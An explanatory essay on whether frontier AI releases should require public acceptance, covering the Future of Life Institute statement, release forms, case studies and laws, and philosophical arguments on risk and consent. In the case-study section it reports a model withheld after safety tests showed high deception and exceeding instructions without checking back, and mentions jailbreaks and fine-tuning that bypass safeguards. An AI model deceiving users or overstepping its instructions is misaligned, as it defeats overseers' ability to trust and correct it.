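# Should very capable AI systems be released only with public acceptance, and whose acceptance counts?

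## What would it mean to require public acceptance before release?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is probably the best-known proposal to require public agreement before anyone builds a very powerful AI system. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, launched it in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures as different as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign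 group Ekō.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes the launch as happening "today" under the date 27 March 2026, but that date presumably belongs to the web page.

An acceptance requirement bars a developer from releasing a system until the relevant public has accepted it. Release means making the system available outside the organisation that built it. The Statement applies the requirement earlier, to development. People voting on a release can look at test results, and some can try the system first, but people voting on development have only forecasts. The case for asking them so early is that a dangerous enough system could do its damage before anyone outside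 the organisation had used it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, repeats both conditions and again applies them to development. However, it requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", whereas the Statement's wording is "will be done". A method that works in one careful laboratory might satisfy "can", but "will" also requires some assurance about how the actual builders behave.

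Neither text defines the public or buy-in. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended such gaps by arguing that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who doubts that anyone would like the Statement once it became policy, replied that child labour was much easier to restrict. Tegmark's point seems right for a campaign, but child-labour laws eventually had to set an age, and a law based on the Statement would have to specify who counts as the public.

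Mowshowitz signed the Statement and reads it narrowly, as a bar on building anything that might plausibly turn out to be superintelligence. On that reading, developers could keep building and releasing ordinary AI systems without seeking public acceptance. A requirement that covered frontier models, the most capable models of the day, would be a much larger intervention.

### Which releases can a developer take back?

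A rule requiring public acceptance before release would not cover internal use, and companies use their systems internally well before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies developing them. According to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and Anthropic made substantial internal use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7. Internal use can also be permanent if the company never offers the system to anyone else, though the company can end it by shutting the system down, at least while it still controls the system. The rule would also not cover the internal use that Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning, which is setting a model to design and train its successors.

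The most limited form of true release gives access only to selected partners. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the model stays on the developer's servers, a few chosen firms reach it through an API (an interface that lets their software send it requests), and the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Paid access for the general public works the same way with more customers. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and points out that a developer who hosts the model can revoke access, track what users do and cap their requests. These controls can't undo what people have already done with the model.

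Releasing downloadable weights is different, because anyone with a copy of the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), nobody can recall such a model, and users can bypass its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or jailbreaking (wording requests to get past its refusals). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks also spread irreversibly across borders. A country that accepts an open-weight release therefore accepts it on behalf of other countries too.

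Developers sometimes move through these forms in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners researched possible harms. A schedule like that would leave time to consult the public between stages, but a model can leak before a planned vote takes place. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, with the weights to follow. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

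The number of people who can use a model may also grow after the public has accepted its release. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, which is what a developer makes available, from access, which depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use it. A model too large for home computers reaches few people on the day its weights appear, but it may reach many more once somebody offers cheap hosting. The public might have accepted the release with only the early, limited access in mind.

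### Four things a public might give

"Buy-in" could mean several things, and campaigners can quote the same poll in support of any of them.

The weakest form of acceptance is tolerance, where people may dislike the system or barely know it exists but don't organise against it. Approval means that people judge the system favourably and say yes when asked whether they want it. "Strong public buy-in" reads most naturally as approval by a lot of people.

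Consent is much more demanding. It is agreement by a person who is informed and free to refuse, and it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong that person. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and approval from everyone else on the ward can't replace it. If an AI system exposes people to serious risk whether or not they use it, requiring consent in this sense would mean that every one of them must agree and have a real way to refuse, so a single refusal would block the release.

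Authorisation through institutions avoids that result. A body with recognised power to decide approves the release under a procedure fixed beforehand. The body might be a parliament, the voters in a referendum, or a citizens' assembly, whose randomly selected members hear evidence and deliberate. Its decision binds even people who lost the vote or never heard about it.

How much power such a body has can vary a great deal. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out a scale for the transfer of decisions from a company or government that would otherwise decide alone:

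- At level 0 the company decides by itself.
- At level 1 a democratic process informs the company, which does what it likes with the advice.
- At level 2 the process produces a complete decision, and the company carries it out unless it uses a preset procedure to amend or veto it.
- At level 3 the decision is binding.
- At level 4 the company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition arises.
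- At level 5 the democratic system also controls when and how such processes run.

Ovadya and colleagues mention that a company might place release decisions at level 2. That would not make public acceptance a requirement, because the company keeps a veto. Level 3 would not either, because the company still chooses when to ask the public and can avoid a refusal by not asking. A rule that no release goes ahead without acceptance needs at least level 4.

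The institute's press release mixes these meanings. Hardin writes of "public buy-in" and later of "broad public consent", and quotes Bengio's wish that the public have "a much stronger say" in decisions. These are roughly approval, consent and a step towards authorisation, and a system could have any one of them without the others.

A technology has social acceptance if people approve of it or tolerate it, and it is morally acceptable if they ought to, whatever they actually think. For decades airlines let passengers smoke in the cabin and most people put up with it, but the practice was hardly acceptable, because the crew breathed the smoke on every shift. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), for instance, uses "public acceptability" for the judgements that members of the public actually make, which is acceptance.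 Philosophers disagree about whether enough acceptance can ever make a release right.

### What a rule would have to settle

Anyone turning "strong public buy-in" into a working rule would have to make at least five choices. The Statement's wording helps with two of them: which systems to cover and what happens by default.

1. **Which systems does the rule cover?** The Statement's line is outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release lowers it to "most cognitive tasks". Two US legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their September 2026 bill, go lower still and count systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,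 Sanders* (2026), among them the capacity to deceive humans. If an acceptance requirement used a line that low, the public would be voting often. Somebody would also have to decide whether a retrained version of an accepted model counts as a new system.

2. **Who is asked?** Ovadya and colleagues call this group the constituent population, and they treat it as an input: a process cannot begin until someone has chosen it. The candidates include the system's users, the citizens of the developer's country and everyone the system might affect.

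3. **What share must agree?** "Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, but a majority of whom? If half the electorate votes and 60 per cent of those voters say yes, then 30 per cent of the electorate has agreed. A rule built on consent would need everybody, while one built on tolerance might need no vote at all.

4. **What happens when there is no answer?** Under the Statement the prohibition stands until both conditions hold, so silence counts as refusal. The opposite rule would let a release go ahead unless the public objected. Most people will never form a view about a particular model, so this default could easily decide more cases than the voting threshold does.

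5. **Can the public change its mind?** Ovadya and colleagues allow for decisions that bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. With a hosted model, withdrawal is practical, since the developer can switch the model off. With downloadable weights it could stop the next version and would do nothing about the copies already in circulation. That is an argument for asking for a larger majority, or a longer wait, before anyone publishes weights.

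### Safe enough, and agreed to

A safety requirement bars release until a system meets some standard of safety, and nobody needs to consult the public. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* contains a simple version, in which developers publish weights once they are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. A safety requirement and a public acceptance requirement give the same answer only when a system both meets the safety standard and has public acceptance, or when it does neither.

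| | The public accepts | The public refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is safe** | Both rules allow release | Only an acceptance requirement stops it |
| **The system is unsafe** | Only a safety requirement stops it | Both rules stop it |

A system could pass every test and still put most of a country's translators out of work. People there might refuse it because they don't want to live with that result, even if they expect no accident. A safety requirement gives them no way to stop it. Some people would refuse whatever the tests showed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of US adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, in polling that the institute released with the Statement. The article's publisher receives money from the institute.

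An acceptance requirement alone would allow the release of a popular assistant that will help a determined user make a pathogen. The people who like the assistant may not know about the danger, or they may know and think the risk is worth taking, perhaps because it falls mainly on others.

Real cases would be less tidy than the table. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and expects developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most things. Someone then has to choose that level, so what looked like a technical test also involves the public's judgement. The Statement's first condition also concerns what scientists believe, so an unsafe system could meet it if the scientists were wrong.

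Even the Statement's supporters describe it in different ways. In the press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains there that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". If Russell's description is complete, the second condition adds no further requirement once the first is met. On Aguirre's view, the public would still have to agree to a superintelligence that every scientist trusted.

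Legislators who borrowed from the Statement have mostly adopted its safety condition. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, quotes the call for "strong public buy-in" in its findings. It would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed several laws, including ones that require the federal government to review AI products for safety before release and let affected communities approve or reject data centres. The bill's acceptance requirement therefore applies to data centres rather than to the release of AI models.

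The September bill's summary does not mention a requirement for public acceptance. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and, for other advanced systems, a temporary pause followed by federal approval before deployment. If Congress passed the bill, voters would have authorised these rules through their representatives, but they would have no say on any particular model. If the public later wanted superintelligence, it would have to get the ban repealed.

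The March bill gives people a veto over a data centre but not over the model inside it, and contains no explanation for the difference. One likely practical reason is that a data centre has neighbours, who are fairly easy to identify.

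## Who decides on releases now?

The public has no vote on AI releases in the United States, China or the European Union. A company in the United States can release a frontier model without anyone's permission, and developers have made most release decisions since 2019. The federal government usually asks only for early access, though in June 2026 it led Anthropic to shut off two models that people were already using. China requires a state assessment before a public launch, while the European Union imposes duties on developers but doesn't require them to get approval.

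### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 became the template for cautious release. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. In February OpenAI published a version about 8 per cent of that size and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared the technology would be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and listed fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses.

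The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It expected that some researchers could build the same thing themselves, but thought that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss what such systems might do.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing scientists who wanted to reproduce the work. In the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI to publish the model and compared it to Photoshop, which does limited damage because everyone knows that people can edit pictures. Anandkumar's complaint still applies to any withheld model, because outsiders can't test whether it is as dangerous as the developer fears while the developer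 has the only copy.

In May OpenAI published a second version, about a quarter of the full size, and called its approach staged release. It shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research. The factors it weighed included how easily people could use each size to generate text, how soon others would replicate it, signs of real-world misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and the views of "stakeholders and experts". It released a half-size version in August and the full model on 5 November. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) is one example of how the press regarded the original warning by then.

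The partners produced evidence between the stages. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. By November Cornell had readers' credibility scores for three sizes of the model: 6.07 out of 10 for the quarter-size model, 6.72 for the half-size model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is a bit too convenient, since a developer who compares each release only with the one before can overlook a large increase across several releases.

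A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

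Meanwhile, OpenAI had lost much of its control over the decision because others were replicating GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Some other developers were holding back their own large models, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Within days two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size model, at an estimated cost of $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI released the full-size original in November. It acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete staged release to study.

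OpenAI had also invited comments by email and talked to policymakers. That was more consultation than most later releases had, but the company chose whom to listen to and how much weight to give their views.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. If the model had been generally available, anyone could have used it to break into systems before their owners repaired them. The company therefore offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. It still published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos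 Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million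 people.

The case for restricting access was strong. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, looked at it on launch day and judged that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The early partners later found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

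Critics complained that Anthropic, a private company, had made a geopolitical choice when it decided which defenders got access. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. A country whose banks or water companies were not on the list had to wait for Anthropic to add them, and its government had no criteria to cite and could appeal only to the company. If two rival governments in a divided country both asked for access to protect the same ministries, Anthropic would have to pick one, or refuse both and leave the ministries exposed.

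The complaint is weaker for the big software firms than for the rest. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, users everywhere get the repair, so an American list protected many people outside America. But it would not have done much for a foreign utility running its own old software, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools. Before the June expansion, Anthropic consulted its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The people an attack would have affected, over 100 million for a typical partner, were represented in those consultations only through the government.

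### Washington asks, then orders

Mythos alarmed officials in Washington, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that it helped change the White House's position on safety measures. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes the procedure. The government develops a classified test of cyber capabilities and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

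As written, the order answers part of the complaint about Glasswing, because an elected government would share in choosing partners. But the developer can still decline to take part, and the order expressly creates no power to license or pre-approve models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

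Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the stricter kind of rule. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10 June 2026) covers his proposal to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Two days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

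"Hundreds of millions of people", in Anthropic's words, suddenly lost access to Fable 5, though Anthropic writes that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for the model. After reviewing a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis for the directive, it replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had better evidence than they shared.

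Anthropic also judged when its own safeguards were good enough, and its timing is open to question. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. By 12 June it was defending the safeguards on Fable 5 as the most effective it had ever deployed. Perhaps the work was nearly finished on 2 June, or Fable's restrictions kept enough of the dangerous ability out of reach. The public later regained access to the model family. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one, lists a successor, Fable 5.1, as generally available from 1 September, and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 as available only to vetted organisations.

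### Models that companies held back

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) describes plans to put the model into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

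OpenAI applied its own standard. Its decision looks sensible on the stated facts, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor candidate for doing more work with less supervision. But outsiders learned those facts only after the company had decided, and no outside body had ordered it to stop.

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for signs of dangerous use. The company had found that these classifiers fell short of what more capable models require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the pause in the same terms. The pause has no end date.

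Press coverage made it easy to confuse the pause with another announcement in the same essay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a release, whereas ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) identifies it as a delay to training. The distinction matters for anyone who wants a say over releases, because a company could resume training in January without releasing its finished models, or release them while training is still paused. Amodei also mentions that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

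Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. They can see far more than the partners who studied GPT-2 could. This access lets them inspect and report, but Anthropic still decides whether to resume releases.

When Amodei first called for a slowdown, the political scientist Dave Karpf objected to the industry policing itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is weaker against a decision to hold a model back, which costs the company sales, than against the next decision to release one. Both decisions rest on the same private judgement, though, and a company that sets a high standard for release can lower it a few months later.

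The government may also be pressing companies to release sooner. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, recounts that Trump threatened in September to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies if they tried to slow development. On 29 September, the day after the Astra news, he hosted their leaders at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord that lets them meet to agree safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate testing before deployment, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and the AI body has no such supervisor.

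### What the law requires before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots. Officials can test the service themselves, and the provider can't lawfully launch it if the filing fails.

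The criteria are partly about safety and partly about political control. The measures forbid content that incites subversion and require services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard for the assessments calls for providers to build a bank of questions that the model should refuse and to show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them, which an unfiltered chatbot could not do. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second bank, made up of questions it should answer. The measures do not cover research or internal use, and since they regulate services, it is less clear how far they apply to a company that only publishes weights for others to run.

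The Chinese public had about a month in 2023 to comment on the draft measures, but it has no formal role in assessing any particular service.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It also has to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

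None of that requires the developer to wait for approval. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, under which they report on a model's risks to the Commission's AI Office around the time of launch. The code includes a step called acceptance, in which the developer uses criteria it wrote itself to determine whether the remaining systemic risk is acceptable before the model goes on the market.

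Congress has not passed a law requiring approval before an AI model is released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, each time they deploy a new frontier model, a report summarizing its catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played in assessing them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Californians can therefore read about a model's dangers on the day it is released, but the law gives them no way to object beforehand. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

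In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation that would add five more checks: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. All five are safety requirements, and none requires public acceptance.

### Has public acceptance ever been a condition?

Public acceptance was not a condition for release in any of these cases, and none of these laws requires it. Among the company decisions, GPT-2 came closest because OpenAI considered outside views along with other factors, but it could have released the model even if all those views were opposed. None of these cases or laws goes beyond level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale for handing over decisions, where the company may ignore the public's advice.

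The public has still had some influence. Voters choose the governments that write these rules, and CyberScoop describes a broad backlash against AI as a defining feature of the November 2026 American midterm elections. But a voter who dislikes a particular model can only hope that the winning candidate does something about it later. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll shows demand for an outside check on safety, but not whether people want to vote on releases themselves.

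Austin quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin answers that nobody elected Altman to make that trade, but current American law lets him make it without being elected.

| Case or law | Who decides | Criterion | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
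| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Risk of misuse, likelihood of replication, evidence from earlier stages | Could send comments; OpenAI also consulted experts and stakeholders of its choosing |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, later in consultation with partners and the US government | Danger of cyberattacks; importance of each recipient's software | None |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended the ban to all users | National security, with no specific details in the letter | None |
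| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Deception and exceeding instructions, by the company's own standard | None; learned of it from the press |
| Pause on general releases, November 2026 | Anthropic | Quality of its misuse classifiers | None |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developer, after an optional government review | Cyber capabilities | Through elected government |
| China's interim measures | Internet regulator, then the provider | Security and political content | Could comment on the draft rules |
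| EU AI Act | Developer; the Commission can intervene | Systemic risk | Through elected institutions |
| California's frontier AI law | Developer | Publication of a safety framework and risk reports | Can read the reports |

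## Why should a developer need society's acceptance?

Companies can lawfully release frontier models without asking the public, but some people argue that they ought to ask, usually for one of four reasons. They say that a release endangers people who never agreed to the danger, that the public did not choose the executives who decide, that one developer's misjudgement can be enough to let a harmful model out, or that a public nobody consulted may turn against the technology. All four are reasons for some kind of check on developers, but it is less clear that the check has to be public acceptance rather than approval by a regulator or an expert panel.

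### Risks that people never agreed to

Philosophers developed the argument from risk with cars, pollution and nuclear power in mind. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of harm wrongs them unless they consent.
2. Releasing a frontier model exposes many people to such a risk, including people who never use it.
3. Those people have not consented.
4. So a developer who releases the model wrongs them.

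The second premise seems right for the most capable models. If attackers use a model to break into a water company's computers, the company's customers are in danger whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. Nobody has asked those customers whether they accept that risk, so most of the dispute is about the first premise.

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Douglas MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, calls it fundamental to moral justification because it separates employment from servitude and surgery from assault. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, argues that we each have a claim against others that they not harm us, and that we can give up this claim by consenting. But this claim may not cover exposure to risk, since a person who faces a risk may never come to harm.

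Thomson doubted that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them. Such a right would naturally explain why it is obviously wrong to play Russian roulette on an unsuspecting man, even if the chamber is empty and he never finds out. But in another of her examples, a landowner throws a log onto a highway where one man walks every morning. A second man is in Hong Kong, but could in principle have flown in and tripped over the log. If imposing any risk infringes a right, the landowner has infringed the rights of everyone who could possibly have got there. Limiting the right to high risks doesn't help much, because the walker might bruise a knee or break his neck, so the log carries no single risk that anyone could measure.

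She concluded that the roulette player acts wrongly only because he imposes a high risk that nothing in the circumstances justifies. On that view, the victim has no special right that consent could waive, and a developer could defend a release by giving good enough reasons for it. The missing consent would then matter much less than it must for the argument to work.

Even philosophers who accept a right against risk have trouble stating it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) points out that anyone who makes toast imposes a tiny risk of a fatal fire on the neighbours, who plainly have no right to forbid it. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy accepts that even slight risks infringe rights but holds that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith replies that a right is worth very little if somebody's wish for toast can outweigh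 it.

Smith gives two cases against the obvious fix, which is to set a threshold below which a risk infringes nobody's rights. In the first, the roulette player picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death falls to one in 600,000, and most people would still want to stop him by force. In the second, a man dumps a toxic chemical into a river with a million people living downstream. Each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which is probably below any sensible threshold, but the chance that he harms somebody is almost two in three.

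Releasing a frontier model resembles dumping the chemical in the river. If a model gave each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death, its developer should expect about 8,000 deaths, although no individual would face a risk worth worrying about. Holm (2016) argues in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that a right against risk probably fails unless someone finds a convincing risk threshold.

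Requiring everyone's actual consent would be even worse. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that you could then stop me from driving through your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates". MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, considered consent the most promising justification for central decisions that impose risks, but thought it impossible to obtain from large numbers of people. He therefore looked at weaker kinds of consent, including what a reasonable person would agree to, and admitted that the versions able to justify more were also more controversial. Hansson is sceptical of hypothetical consent, because people follow different rules when they don't know the odds. A cancer patient hoping for a cure and a healthy parent of three might reasonably disagree about releasing the same model.

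Hansson keeps everyone's right not to face risks from other people's actions, but allows it to be overridden. He tests several rules for when that can happen. If any greater benefit were enough, we could sacrifice one person for the convenience of others. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, she could stop all traffic, since strangers' driving does nothing for her. But she does benefit from a system that lets her drive too. The exchange can also be indirect. She puts up with fumes from a factory whose product she never buys, while that factory's customers put up with fumes from the one that supplies her. Hansson also requires fairness, because otherwise a class of workers might do all the dangerous jobs and be only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He concludes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking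 that works to her advantage".

This answer gives no individual a veto, but it still requires a lot from developers. To defend a release, a developer would have to show that the water company's customer comes out ahead and gets a fair share of the gains, not just that the total benefits exceed the total harm. That might be easy to show for a customer whose doctor uses the model, but much harder for a farmer with no internet connection, who would face the same danger from an engineered virus and get little in return.

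Hansson's rule doesn't require anybody to ask the farmer. A government could in principle set fair terms, with safety rules, taxes and compensation, without holding a vote. The reply is that somebody has to judge whether the terms are fair, and a company that profits from the release is badly placed to do it.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that people are wronged when their safety depends on somebody who can impose a risk on them at will and with impunity. They call this domination. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn’t ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test", his mother complained. No law required the company or the state to consult the people on those streets. Good intentions wouldn't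 remove the complaint, because the residents would still depend on the company's goodwill, which it could withdraw.

AI developers face some checks. In June, a government directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. But the people at risk had no direct control over that decision either. A vote would give them some control, and so might a court that could hear their objections or a regulator that had to answer them. The argument from domination therefore supports giving the people at risk real power over such decisions, and public acceptance is one way to do that.

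### Nobody chose the people who decide

In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Amodei also said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* quotes a harsher complaint from the technology critic Tristan Harris, that about six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of never asking people whether they wanted chatbots.

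Written out, the argument is:

1. Anyone who makes a decision with grave consequences for everybody needs authority from the people affected.
2. Releasing some frontier models is a decision of that kind.
3. The executives who now decide have no such authority.
4. So they must obtain it before they release those models.

Amodei conceded something close to the third premise, but his remedy was "responsible and thoughtful regulation", which would come from a legislature and wouldn't require the public to accept any particular model.

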